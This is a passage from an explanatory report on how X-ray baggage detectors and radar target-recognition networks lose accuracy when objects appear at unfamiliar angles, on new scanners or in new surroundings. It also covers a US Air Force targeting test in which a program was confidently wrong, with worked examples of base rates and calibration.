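In *Seeing Through the Data*, Isaac-Medina, Yucer and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns in what detectors miss. They trained six detectors on three public collections of baggage images: OPIXray, SIXray and PIDray. For every detector and collection, the typical missed item took up less of the image than the typical prohibited item did.

Either end-on views or small items could produce this pattern. Comparing items of the same kind helps distinguish the two explanations. In the PIDray tests, the median box around missed bullets was 25 to 79 percent smaller than the median box around all bullets, depending on the detector and the test. For several other kinds of item, the missed ones were about as large as the rest or larger.

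The size of the box is also a poor guide to orientation, because the box's edges run parallel to the edges of the picture. An object 100 pixels long and 5 wide that lies along the picture's edge fits a box of 500 square pixels. If it is turned 45 degrees within the picture, it needs a box about 74 pixels on each side, or some 5,500 square pixels. Box size therefore does not distinguish in-plane turns, which only tilt the object's image, from the out-of-plane turns that shrink it to a line. Isaac-Medina and colleagues did not measure the angle at which any item lay, so their finding is about size.

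On the PIDray collection, the best detector had an average precision of 0.906 when a bag held one prohibited item and 0.896 when it held several, but 0.765 when someone had hidden the item on purpose. Hiding an item may change its angle as well as cover it with other objects, and the scores don't separate the two effects.

*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (Cani, Diou and colleagues, 2025) lists 15 public collections used for this kind of research. Images in OPIXray are graded by how much other objects cover the item. DVXray (2024) has 32,000 images in pairs that show each bag from two sides, and DET-COMPASS (2025) matches X-ray images with ordinary photographs of the same objects. The list's short descriptions mention hidden items, overlapping items and different scanners as test conditions, but not orientation. The Duke team deliberately varied orientation,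 so a collection like theirs could show whether a detector recognizes items at new angles if researchers kept some angles of each item only for testing, as Cooper and colleagues did with model airplanes.

### When the scanner changes

A detector can also fail when it is moved to a different scanner. Scanners differ in their beams, sensors and colour schemes, and they wear with age, so the same bag can look noticeably different on two machines. To test this, the EDS collection includes scans of packages from three machines. In their comparison, Cani and colleagues trained ten detectors on images from one of these machines and tested them on images from another. The table gives the average precision of five of these detectors on this test and on three collections without a planned change of scanner.

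| Detector | EDS, new scanner | SIXray | HiXray | PIDray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-DETR | 0.653 | 0.893 | 0.857 | 0.852 |
| YOLOv8 with Next-ViT | 0.588 | 0.906 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| DINO | 0.560 | 0.902 | 0.849 | 0.802 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.547 | 0.901 | 0.845 | 0.897 |
| YOLOv8 with LIM | 0.446 | 0.827 | 0.828 | 0.800 |

(The DINO in this table is a detector, unrelated to the image-matching network of the same name in the warehouse tests.) All five did much worse on EDS, and Co-DETR, which relates distant parts of the picture to one another, lost the least. LIM, an addition designed for X-ray images, made YOLOv8 less accurate on every collection in the table.

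EDS also contains different items, so the drop doesn't isolate the scanner's effect. A fair baseline would be the scores of the same detectors trained and tested on a single EDS machine. Items also tended to appear larger on the first machine, where 73 percent covered more than 96 by 96 pixels, compared with 29 percent on the second. A detector trained on the first machine and tested on the second therefore has to recognise items that appear smaller as well as in different colours.

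The test didn't involve turning the items, so none of this is evidence about orientation. A tester could measure the effect of the scanner by scanning one bag in the same position on two machines, then measure the effect of orientation by turning the item inside it and scanning the bag again on the first machine.

Researchers still treat scanner differences as an unsolved problem. In *CRaFT-XDet*, Hossain, Mahin and colleagues (2026) present a detector meant to ignore features peculiar to one scanner. They didn't know which scanner had made each training image, so they grouped images with similar backgrounds and treated each group as if it came from a different scanner. They trained the detector on SIXray and report that it also performed well on OPIXray and HiXray without retraining. But these datasets also differ in their bags and items. SIXray and HiXray share no categories, so the detector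 can't have been labelling the same kinds of item in both.

The more laborious solution is to collect new training images on each type of scanner. The two Duke projects did this, and their scores for sharp objects were nearly the same on the Rapiscan and Smiths machines. More images from the same angles would not have helped in the same way with a knife that showed only its edge, because the scanner has to record such a knife from another direction.

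### From two views to a volume

Two X-ray views at right angles cannot always show how a bag's contents are arranged. A ray's strength at the detector gives the total of μ*t* along its path. For example, a slice through a bag might be divided into a grid of four cells. The horizontal rays give totals of 1 for the top row and 3 for the bottom row, and the vertical rays give 1 for the left column and 3 for the right. The table shows two sets of contents that fit all four totals.

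| Cell | First possibility | Second possibility |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom right | 3 | 2 |

A diagonal ray through the top left and bottom right cells distinguishes the two cases, because its total is 4 in one and 2 in the other. Computed tomography (CT) applies the same method to a whole bag. The scanner measures rays from many directions around it, and a program calculates how strongly each of millions of small cells absorbs them. This produces a three-dimensional image. CASRA's *Science Security* (2020), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre for security screening, describes how a screener can rotate the image through 360 degrees and view slices of it.

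CT removes most of the difficulty caused by overlap, because objects lying one above the other occupy different cells of the scanned volume. The screener can also turn this volume, so the view no longer depends on how the bag lay on the belt, and an object that looks like a line from one direction shows its shape from another.

CT could also help with training detectors. A CT volume includes the whole object, unlike a flat picture or the view from a single depth camera, so rotating it about any axis gives a realistic new orientation.

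An object can still lie at any angle in a 3D scan, so a detector that searches the scan must either learn to recognise the object at every angle or be designed to handle rotation. A thin object may be only a cell or two thick, and reconstruction errors can blur it. Screeners have little time to rotate the image. Schwaninger gives typical inspection times of three to five seconds when many passengers are waiting. Seeing an object's shape clearly doesn't help a screener who has never learned that the object is prohibited.

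CT is slower and much more expensive than flat imaging. Cani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the vast majority of X-ray scanners in use, at airports and elsewhere, still made flat images, usually from one direction. CASRA also asks whether reading CT images requires the same visual abilities as reading flat ones. Airports have selected staff partly for their ability to recognise rotated objects, which may matter less when a computer can rotate the image.

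### Who makes the decision

Scanners already search for explosives automatically by estimating what a region of the bag is made of. That estimate depends much less on orientation than the region's outline does. People have mostly done the searching for guns, knives and other items that have to be recognised by shape.

The European Civil Aviation Conference, an organisation of national aviation authorities, now has a common test method for "automated prohibited item detection systems", and scanners that use such software can be certified against it. Isaac-Medina and colleagues call it the first international standard of its kind, and possibly the first for object detection in any field. A single pass mark could still hide a weakness at particular angles, as average accuracy did in the airplane experiments.

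In the United States, the TSA tested prototypes of the Rapiscan system, which added the detector's boxes to the image that screeners already used. Liang and colleagues describe a longer-term goal in which screeners would examine only the bags that set off an alarm, or the whole system would be automatic. A screener who examines every bag may notice a knife that the software has missed, but nobody would look at that bag if screeners saw only the alarms.

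People still do most of the inspection, according to Cani and colleagues, and *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used* notes that the final decision has traditionally been the screener's. Screeners can go for long periods without seeing a real weapon, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Many airports therefore project stored X-ray images of weapons onto the images of real bags and record whether the screener reacts. Under European rules, screeners who score too low must have more training.

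These projected images also have an orientation problem. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 and judged that 34 percent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. One flaw is a threat that lies at 45 degrees among neatly packed belongings and seems to float. Screeners may learn to spot the odd angle instead of the weapon, which would raise their score without making the airport safer.

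Covert tests, in which someone carries a real prohibited item to the checkpoint, are more realistic. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1,184 covert tests carried out at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. All the items were in cabin baggage, and screeners found 79 percent of them. Screeners did better on the projected images, but those who scored well on the images also tended to do well in the covert tests.

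Buser and colleagues don't report the results by viewing angle, but the airport's staff rated the difficulty of each test after reviewing the X-ray image. The odds of finding the item were about eight times lower in the hardest group than in the easiest, and an awkward angle may have been one reason for a high difficulty rating. The airport's scanners took one or two pictures of each bag and didn't detect explosives automatically, so the 79 percent may not apply to newer equipment. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators had got banned items through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests. The investigators carried some of those items on their bodies, so the figure doesn't measure baggage screening alone.

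The Smiths detector caught 95.5 percent of firearms, but it was tested on weapons like those in its training images, and the covert tests used different items, bags and machines. These figures therefore do not show that the detector is better than a screener.

### One gun in 200,000 bags

The rarity of weapons also affects how useful an alarm is. TSA officers found 4,239 firearms in carry-on bags in 2018, as Liang and colleagues note. With about 2.5 million passengers a day, that is one gun for every 215,000 passengers. Assume, to keep the numbers simple, that each passenger has one bag and that one bag in 200,000 contains a gun. (The true rate must be somewhat higher than the rate of discoveries, because some guns go unnoticed.)

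A million bags would then contain 5 guns. At the rates measured on the Smiths scanner, the detector would find 4.8 of them on average. It would also raise false alarms on 1 percent of the other bags, which is 10,000. About one alarm in 2,100 would be for a real gun.

The same detector looks far more reliable in the laboratory. The test included 1,300 scans with firearms and 15,000 ordinary bags. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, the detector would raise about 1,240 correct alarms and 150 false ones, so 89 percent of its alarms would be correct. The difference comes entirely from how common guns are in the two groups of bags.

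Now suppose that all 5 guns lie at an awkward angle, at which the detector finds only 70 percent of guns (a figure invented for this example). Missed guns rise from an average of 0.2 to 1.5 per million bags, while false alarms stay at 10,000. Staff could not detect the change from the alarms they see. Only covert tests or a study that varied the angle would reveal it.

The airport could lower the detector's threshold to catch more of these guns. If that doubled the false alarms, it would add 10,000 per million bags to find, at best, one or two more guns. A second view or a CT scan can reveal the gun's shape without lowering the threshold.

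Whether the false alarms are tolerable depends on how long each one takes to clear. A scanner working at 1,500 bags an hour would produce 15 false alarms an hour, while a real gun would pass through about once every 133 hours. Dismissing the 15 alarms on the screen, at five seconds each, would take a screener little more than a minute, but opening each bag for three minutes would take 45 minutes of every hour. The detector for sharp objects, with its 3 percent false-alarm rate, would add another 45 alarms an hour.

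## Radar target recognition: vehicles seen from a new angle

Automated target recognition often uses radar, which works at night and through cloud. Radar measures what bounces back from an object, rather than what passes through it as an X-ray baggage scanner does. Turning a truck by five degrees can replace most of the bright points in its radar image, even though a photograph of the truck would barely change.

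### Making a picture from echoes

A radar measures how far away each reflecting surface is by sending out a pulse and timing the echoes. Pulses with a wider band of frequencies can distinguish surfaces that are closer together. The smallest gap they can distinguish is *c* / (2*B*), where *c* is the speed of light and *B* is the width of the band, so a band of 1,200 megahertz can distinguish surfaces 12.5 centimetres apart.

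The timing of an echo alone doesn't show whether it came from the left or the right. With a one-metre antenna and a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, the beam is about 150 metres wide at a distance of 5 kilometres, far too wide to show the parts of a tank. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) solves this by moving the antenna, usually on an aircraft or a satellite. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, explain that the motion shifts the frequency of each echo, much as the pitch of a siren changes when it passes. A program uses these shifts to work out where along the flight path each echo came from. At 5 kilometres, combining the echoes from 260 metres of flight separates points 30 centimetres apart.

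A radar image looks like a grainy map of the ground. Metal objects are usually bright, and the areas behind them are black because no pulses reach them.

### Why the bright points change

A vehicle appears in this map mainly as a cluster of bright points. A flat metal panel reflects like a mirror, so it sends a strong echo back only when it faces the radar. Two surfaces at right angles, such as the side of a truck and the ground beside it, bounce the pulse twice and return it over a wider range of directions.

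Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition*, give the usual formula for such points. In simplified form, the echo from a straight edge of length *L* is proportional to

sin(*x*) / *x*, with *x* = 2π*L* sin(θ) / λ

where λ is the wavelength and θ is how far the edge has turned from facing the radar. The echo first drops to zero when sin(θ) = λ / (2*L*). For a one-metre edge and a wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, that happens after a turn of 0.9 degrees.

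Echoes from two reflecting points in the same pixel can also reinforce or cancel each other, depending on the difference in the points' distances from the radar. If the points are 30 centimetres apart across the radar's line of sight, turning the vehicle by about 1.5 degrees is enough to switch between reinforcing and cancelling.

Jones and Bhanu (2001), in *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images*, checked how many of the 40 strongest points in real images of a T-72 tank stayed in place as the tank's heading changed. Very few persisted through even 5 degrees, though some disappeared and came back. Their recognition system stored a separate model of each vehicle for every degree of heading.

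A SAR image resembles a map, so when a vehicle turns on the spot, its outline rotates in the image. But the radar still illuminates the vehicle from the same side, so it lights different surfaces, and a different part of the vehicle casts the shadow. Rotating the old image would wrongly turn the shadow as well, so rotated copies, which help with photographs, are a poor substitute for new radar images.

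A steeper depression angle also shortens the vehicle's shadow and brings the top of the vehicle closer to the radar than its base. The top's echo then arrives early, so the top appears too near the aircraft in the image, an effect called layover. On flat ground, an object of height *h* seen at a depression angle *d* casts a shadow of length *h* / tan(*d*), and its top shifts by *h* × tan(*d*). The table gives both for an object 2 metres tall.

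| Depression angle | Shadow (metres) | Shift of the top (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 15° | 7.5 | 0.5 |
| 17° | 6.5 | 0.6 |
| 30° | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| 45° | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 60° | 1.2 | 3.5 |

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, note that even fairly small changes in heading or depression angle can alter the dominant points in a vehicle's radar image. Images of the same type of vehicle then vary more, and different types become harder to tell apart.

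### Ten vehicles and a two-degree test

Most published results come from MSTAR, a collection of SAR images that the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996. It shows ten types of vehicle, including the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a self-propelled howitzer, an army truck and a bulldozer. Liu, Li and colleagues estimate in *ATRNet-STAR* (2025) that more than half of the studies in this field still rely on MSTAR.

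In the standard test, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and names the vehicles in 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Accuracy has been near 99 percent for several years. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) reached about 98 percent even with a general vision-language model, by adjusting a small part of it while showing it each training image twice.

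These scores are weak evidence of how well a system recognises vehicles from new angles. A change from 17 to 15 degrees lengthens the shadow of a 2-metre object by one metre and moves the object's top by 10 centimetres. The training images also cover almost every degree of heading, so each test image shows a vehicle at nearly the same heading as one of them. In the version of the test that Fu and colleagues describe, the training and test images even show the same individual vehicles.

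MSTAR's harder tests still use training images taken at 17 degrees, but the test images are taken at 30 or 45. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) compared 18 methods and found an average accuracy of 98.2 percent at 30 degrees but only 76.3 percent at 45, where the best method scored 91.7 percent and the worst 36.3, close to guessing. The 30-degree result suggests that a gap of 13 degrees lowers accuracy only slightly, but these tests include only three or four types of vehicle. A network may be able to tell a howitzer from a scout car at an angle where it would confuse two similar trucks.

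### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

A network can also score well on MSTAR by recognising the ground. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. ConvNeXt, pretrained on photographs and then trained on these frames, named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

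Researchers had reported by 2005 that MSTAR's training and test images share the same ground clutter, possibly because each vehicle stayed parked on one patch of ground while the aircraft flew past at different angles. The relevant details of the collection are not public. Ramirez and colleagues note, as another possible clue, that their model mostly confused the BMP-2 with the BTR-70 personnel carrier, and that both come from a different site than most of the other vehicles.

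A long shadow can reach past the blanked square, so part of the 73.3 percent accuracy could come from the vehicle. That part is probably small, because accuracy was only 1.6 points higher with a smaller, 64-pixel square, which leaves much more of any shadow visible.

Liu and colleagues built ATRNet-STAR to be a harder and more varied collection. A drone recorded 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks, at depression angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees and in five kinds of place, including a city, a factory and woodland. The collection has about 97,000 distinct images. (The published total of 194,324 counts each one twice, in two coordinate systems.)

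Shaya repeated the controls on this collection, using only the vehicle's surroundings and then only the vehicle. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for ConvNeXt and for SARATR-X, a "foundation model" first trained to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images. For the last column, the networks were trained on vehicles in two simple landscapes and tested on vehicles in three cluttered ones.

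| Network and input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same places | ATRNet-STAR, new places |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, whole image | 99.1 | 90.8 | 22.8 |
| ConvNeXt, vehicle only | 98.5 | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| ConvNeXt, surroundings only | 73.3 | 63.3 | 6.9 |
| SARATR-X, whole image | 99.1 | 91.3 | 16.8 |
| SARATR-X, vehicle only | – | – | 26.1 |
| SARATR-X, surroundings only | 79.2 | 67.5 | 6.0 |

The surroundings helped recognition in familiar places but hurt it in new ones, where ConvNeXt scored 8 points higher when it was given only the vehicle. SARATR-X used the surroundings more than ConvNeXt, by 4 to 6 points, although the two scored almost the same on whole images. Shaya suggests that SARATR-X may have learned a lot about terrain from being trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images, but did not test this.

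Such shortcuts can hide orientation failures. A network that can't recognise a vehicle from a steeper angle may still name it correctly if the ground beside it looks much the same as in training, and the tester will conclude that the network can handle the new angle. On a real mission the ground would be new too, and the failure would appear. Most published MSTAR scores at 30 and 45 degrees are for whole or cropped images that include some ground, so they may be too high.

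### The gap to the nearest training angle

In one test, Liu and colleagues trained networks only on images taken at 15 degrees. ConvNeXt, which reached 96.0 percent when trained on all four angles, scored 63.2 percent at 30 degrees, 45.1 at 45 and 21.3 at 60. SARATR-X, which had been trained on radar images beforehand, did slightly worse at all three angles, with 58.1, 41.2 and 20.5 percent, so that earlier training did not solve the problem either.

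In another of their tests, the training images showed vehicles only at headings from 0 to 60 degrees, one sixth of the circle. On the other headings, the best network, a transformer pretrained on photographs, was right 29.0 percent of the time, and SARATR-X 26.4 percent. SARATR-X scored 46.7 percent between 300 and 360 degrees but only 28.9 percent between 60 and 120, although both ranges border the trained one. This is probably because most vehicles look alike on the left and right, so a heading of 330 degrees gives roughly the mirror image of a heading of 30, which is within the trained range. Outlines seem to matter here, as they did in the maps of airplane orientations.

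These tests don't show whether training on several angles helps. To find out, Shaya kept the amount of training data fixed, as Cooper and colleagues had done with model airplanes. Every network trained on 230 images of each vehicle type, however many depression angles they came from. Shaya trained networks on all 14 combinations of one, two or three of the four angles, and tested each network at the angles left out. Every result is an average of three training runs.

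Accuracy averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45. Guessing would score 2.5 percent. Networks trained at one angle scored between 83 and 89 percent on held-back images from that angle. That baseline is probably a little high, because some of those images could be near-duplicates of training images taken at neighbouring headings. The table gives the results for networks trained at a single angle.

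| Trained at | Tested at 15° | Tested at 30° | Tested at 45° | Tested at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | – | 54.6 | 41.0 | 22.4 |
| 30° | 58.5 | – | 71.0 | 30.0 |
| 45° | 47.4 | 71.9 | – | 41.6 |
| 60° | 29.7 | 38.7 | 49.8 | – |

The effect depends on more than the size of the gap. A 15-degree gap reduced recognition much less between 30 and 45 degrees than between 45 and 60. Shaya suggests that shadows, layover and the main bright points all change fastest at steep angles. Geometry supports this for layover, which shifts the top of a 2-metre object by another 1.5 metres between 45 and 60 degrees. But shadows change fastest at shallow angles, so they can't explain the difference.

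Training at more angles did not help. When the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, networks trained at one, two and three angles averaged 57.9, 57.5 and 56.3 percent. In a test at 45 degrees, a network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0 percent, and one trained at both 30 and 60 scored 71.3. Replacing half the 30-degree images with 15-degree ones lowered the score to 63.9 percent, because the network had fewer images from the most useful angle.

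This result applies to a fixed and fairly small number of images. An air force that can add images at a second angle without giving up any at the first might do better, but Shaya did not test that. For the official results, Liu and colleagues trained ConvNeXt on nearly three times as many 15-degree images as Shaya did. Their network scored about 9 points higher at 30 degrees and 4 points higher at 45, but about a point lower at 60. The two studies used different training settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that more images from one angle help mainly at nearby angles.

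The percentages also come from tests on 40 civilian vehicles, many of them similar cars and trucks. Military vehicles have turrets, guns and more angular armour, which could make them easier or harder to recognise from a new angle. Shaya could not measure gaps smaller than 15 degrees. The networks in these tests were given the whole image, so the vehicles' surroundings may have raised the scores.

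### When only some types are missing

A military reference library is more likely to show some vehicle types from all sides and others from only a few than to lack the same angle for every type. Shaya imitated this by training on two depression angles and withholding the second for 10 of the 40 types. These 10 types had all 230 of their images at the first angle, as in the earlier experiment, while the other 30 had half their images at each angle. The group of 10 changed from run to run until every type had been in it. The table gives accuracy at the second angle.

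| Full angle → withheld angle | No type has images there | Missing types, when 30 others have them | The 30 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0 | 68.6 | 85.6 |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0 | 28.7 | 81.1 |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4 | 9.0 | 68.6 |

Training on images of the other types made the network worse at recognising the missing ones. In the last row, accuracy on the missing types fell from 22.4 to 9.0 percent, although their training images had not changed. The network labelled 89.5 percent of these images as one of the 30 other types. Guessing evenly among the 40 labels would have produced one of those 30 types about 75 percent of the time.

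According to Shaya, the network uses the angle itself as a clue. During training, every image taken at 60 degrees shows one of the 30 types, so the network learns to rule out the other 10 when an image looks like it was taken at 60 degrees. The experiment may strengthen this association slightly, because those 10 types had twice as many images at 15 degrees as the others.

The effect matters most for an adversary's equipment. An army can record its own trucks and tanks from any angle, but it may have only a few images of a foreign vehicle, all taken from wherever a satellite or aircraft passed. The US Air Force's missile test, described below, also involved a missing view. These results suggest that adding training images of friendly and civilian vehicles could make the foreign one harder to recognise. Out of 200 images of a missing type in the last row, the network would identify about 18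 correctly and label about 179 as one of the 30 familiar types. An analyst might then overlook an enemy launcher because the software had labelled it a truck. If the truck were the missing type, the software could label it a launcher and put civilians in danger.

A tester who looked only at the overall score could easily miss the problem. The 30 other types scored 68.6 percent at the same angle and made up three quarters of the vehicles, so the overall score would be about 54 percent. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident, but the reported results include labels but no confidence scores, so a confidence threshold might catch some of the errors.

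### Using the angle and taking another look

The aircraft's instruments record the depression angle, so software can check it against the library. Shaya proposes measuring the gap between that angle and the library's angles for each candidate type, and passing the image to an analyst when the gap is large. Choosing the candidates is difficult. If the software checks only the type the network predicts, it will usually find no gap, because the network tends to predict types that are in the library at that angle. If it checks every type that might be present, a single poorly covered type will send every image at that angle to the analyst. The rule would work best where other intelligence can narrow the list of candidates.

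Heading is harder to check because the radar doesn't measure it directly. In *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness*, Brient, Velasco-Forero and Kassab (2026) used range profiles, which record the strength of a target's echo at each distance but do not form a picture. Telling the network which way the target faced raised accuracy by about 7 percent on average. A tracking program could estimate that angle with a median error of 5 degrees, and most of the gain remained when the network used these estimates.

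Bhanu and Jones (2002), in *Exploiting azimuthal variance of scatterers for multiple-look SAR recognition*, found that recognition results for the same vehicle were independent even at slightly different headings. Because the bright points are so sensitive to heading, a second radar image from a few degrees away is almost a fresh attempt, whereas repeated pictures of a kneeling worker tend to fail together. Flying round the vehicle at the same height would probably help much less when the depression angle is missing from the training images, because every new image would be taken from that same angle.

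### Filling the library with simulated images

Nobody can record radar images of every vehicle at every angle, on every kind of ground and with every turret position. A simulator can calculate such images from a 3D model. Salsa, the simulator that Camus and colleagues describe, follows rays from the radar as they bounce between the parts of a vehicle and the ground.

The 3D models of the ten MSTAR vehicles came from the internet and were not adjusted to match the real machines. The simulation covered three depression angles (16, 17 and 18 degrees) and 720 headings for each vehicle, for a total of 21,600 radar images. One graphics card generated them in about seven minutes. A recognition system trained only on these images identified about 86 percent of the vehicles in real MSTAR images taken at a depression angle of 15 degrees.

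Much of this accuracy depended on how the ground was simulated. The system scored 77.9 percent without radar reflections between vehicle and ground, 79.4 percent with perfectly flat ground, and 82.3 to 86.4 percent with rough ground, depending on which of nine kinds was used. In practice nobody would know in advance which kind to choose, so Camus and colleagues mixed all nine in training and reached 87 percent.

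That is 12 points below the usual MSTAR score, but it may be a better measure of how well a system recognises vehicles. The training program added random background clutter to the simulated images, so the system could not learn which patch of the real field went with which vehicle.

Earlier attempts to train on simulated images had mixed results. Camus and colleagues report accuracy of 55 to 71 percent for several of them. One attempt reached almost 95 percent on a dataset in which the simulated vehicles closely matched the real ones and the headings covered only 70 degrees. The same approach fell to 66 percent in a slightly less favourable test.

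A network can also generate missing views from real images taken at headings on either side. *SAR Target Image Generation Method Using Azimuth-Controllable Generative Adversarial Network* (2023) reports that this raised accuracy on different versions of the T-72 from 94.2 to 98.1 percent when the known headings were 5 degrees apart, and from 93.5 to 97.4 percent when they were 10 degrees apart. The gains were limited for wider gaps, where the real images have less in common with the missing view.

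A simulator can draw a vehicle at 60 degrees as easily as at 17. But Camus and colleagues simulated angles within 3 degrees of the test angle, so their 87 percent result doesn't show how well simulation would fill a large gap in angle. A direct test would add simulated 60-degree images of the missing types to Shaya's partial library and check whether accuracy rose above 9 percent.

Simulation also needs a 3D model, which may not exist for a new or secret vehicle, and the model has to match the vehicle's current state. When Jones and Bhanu compared real images of a T-72 with its turret straight and with its turret turned 45 degrees, only 17 percent of the 40 strongest points were in exactly the same place. Camus and colleagues kept each vehicle in a single configuration and plan to vary turrets and removable parts such as fuel tanks.

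## Two US military tests: a missile seen from above, and Marines who somersaulted

Any researcher can repeat a test on MSTAR, but armed forces also test recognition software on their own data and publish little about the results. Two American tests became public because officials talked about them. In one, a program gave wrong answers with high confidence after the sensor and viewing angle changed. In the other, a system trained to detect people missed eight Marines who approached it in unusual ways.

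### One missile, then several

Major General Daniel Simpson described the first test in December 2021, when he was the US Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an experimental program first worked on angled views of one surface-to-surface missile, all from the same sensor. A second sensor then supplied views of several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the Air Force for giving it the wrong training data.

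Defense One reports that Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson spoke on a Monday. The photograph *Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, USAF Delivers Remarks at DoDIIS21* (Scrinopskie, 2021) shows him addressing a defence intelligence conference on Monday 6 December, so he probably made the remarks there. Some retellings claim more than he did. Air Force Times, for example, writes that the program scored about 25 percent "in real conditions", although Defense One described a test of an experimental program.

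The public account doesn't name the program, describe its design or give the number of images. With 20 images, 5 correct answers would be consistent with a true accuracy of about 10 to 50 percent. With 2,000 images and the same share correct, the range would be about 23 to 27 percent. The size of the drop is also unknown, because Defense One reports only that the program "performed well" under the original conditions.

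The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed, although Defense One calls the change "a subtle tweak". The second sensor may have had a different resolution or recorded a different kind of data. The number of missiles alone could explain a score of 25 percent. A program that always reports one missile per image would find a quarter of the missiles in images that show four, whatever the angle. A program that finds each missile 70 percent of the time would find all four in only 24 percent of such images.

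The angle could also explain the score. In Shaya's radar tests, networks trained at a depression angle of 15 degrees were right 22 percent of the time at 60 degrees. To separate the causes, the Air Force would have to test both sensors at both angles on single and multiple missiles, and Simpson described two of those eight combinations.

Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, says that programs become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point and too little from others. Defense One reports that armed forces often have plenty of overhead imagery but very little of any other kind, and can't easily photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from all sides. Simpson's program apparently had the opposite gap, because it had learned from oblique views and failed on overhead ones.

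### When confidence and accuracy differ by 65 points

A system is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9, 90 percent should be correct. To measure this, testers sort the answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's accuracy with its average confidence:

calibration error = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |accuracy − average confidence|

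Here *n* is the number of answers in a group and *N* is the total. For example, a program might give 100 answers with 0.9 confidence and get 90 right, and 100 with 0.6 confidence and get 40 right. The first group adds nothing to the error. The second has a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy and contains half the answers, so the calibration error is 0.1.

Simpson's words could mean that the program's average confidence was 0.9, in which case its calibration error was at least 0.65 no matter how the testers grouped the answers. They could also mean that the program was highly confident in 90 percent of its answers.

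Both readings count against a rule such as "act when confidence is above 90 percent". On the second reading, if "highly confident" means above that threshold, the rule accepts 90 of every 100 answers. Only 25 of the 100 are right, so at least 65 of the accepted answers are wrong. The first reading doesn't show how many answers pass a threshold of 0.9, but it does show that a threshold of 0.8 would work poorly. For the average confidence to reach 0.9, at least half the answers must have had a confidence of 0.8 or more. Only a quarter of all answers were right, so at most half of the answers that met the 0.8 threshold were correct.

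A threshold also expresses a judgement about costs. If a correct action brings a benefit *B* and a wrong one does harm *H*, acting is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds

*H* / (*B* + *H*)

A threshold of 0.9 therefore suits a case where a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. If *B* is the benefit of a correct action and the true chance of being right is 0.25, each action produces on average 0.25*B* − 0.75 × 9*B*, a loss of 6.5*B*, although the commander who set the threshold would expect to break even at worst.

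### Why an unfamiliar view can raise confidence

A softmax divides a network's confidence among its labels, even if none of them fits. This explains why some label always comes first, but not why its confidence would be high.

An invented program with two labels, "missile" and "truck", shows how this can happen. It uses one measurement, *r*, which is an object's length in the image divided by its width. In the training images, all taken at an oblique angle, trucks have a ratio of about 2 and missiles about 4. The program's confidence in "missile" is

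1 / (1 + e^(−2(*r* − 3)))

and its confidence in "truck" is the remainder. The table gives its answers for two familiar objects and two unfamiliar ones.

| Object | Length divided by width | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck, oblique view | 2 | Truck | 0.88 |
| Missile, oblique view | 4 | Missile | 0.88 |
| Missile standing upright, from straight above | 1 | Truck | 0.98 |
| Fallen tree | 8 | Missile | 0.99995 |

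From above, the standing missile is a small, compact shape, and the program labels it a truck with more confidence than it has for a real truck. The formula measures how far an object is from the boundary between the two labels, which lies at 3. It doesn't measure how far the object is from anything in the training images. A real network uses hundreds or thousands of measurements, but its last layer works in much the same way. (Simpson didn't say whether the missiles in the Air Force test were upright.)

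Training tends to make such errors more confident. Changing the 2 in the exponent to a 4 leaves every answer the same but raises the confidence for ordinary trucks and missiles from 0.88 to 0.98. Training tends to produce this change because it brings the confidence in the right label on the training images closer to 1. It also raises the confidence in the wrong answer for the standing missile to 0.9997.

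A network's confidence can be low when it misidentifies an object in an unfamiliar pose. When Inception-v3 was wrong about objects in random poses, its median confidence was 0.21. But it divided its confidence among 1,000 labels. With only two labels, the higher score is always at least 0.5. A targeting program with a short list of labels may therefore assign higher confidence to its wrong answers than a general-purpose network would.

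### Recalibration, novelty detectors and ensembles

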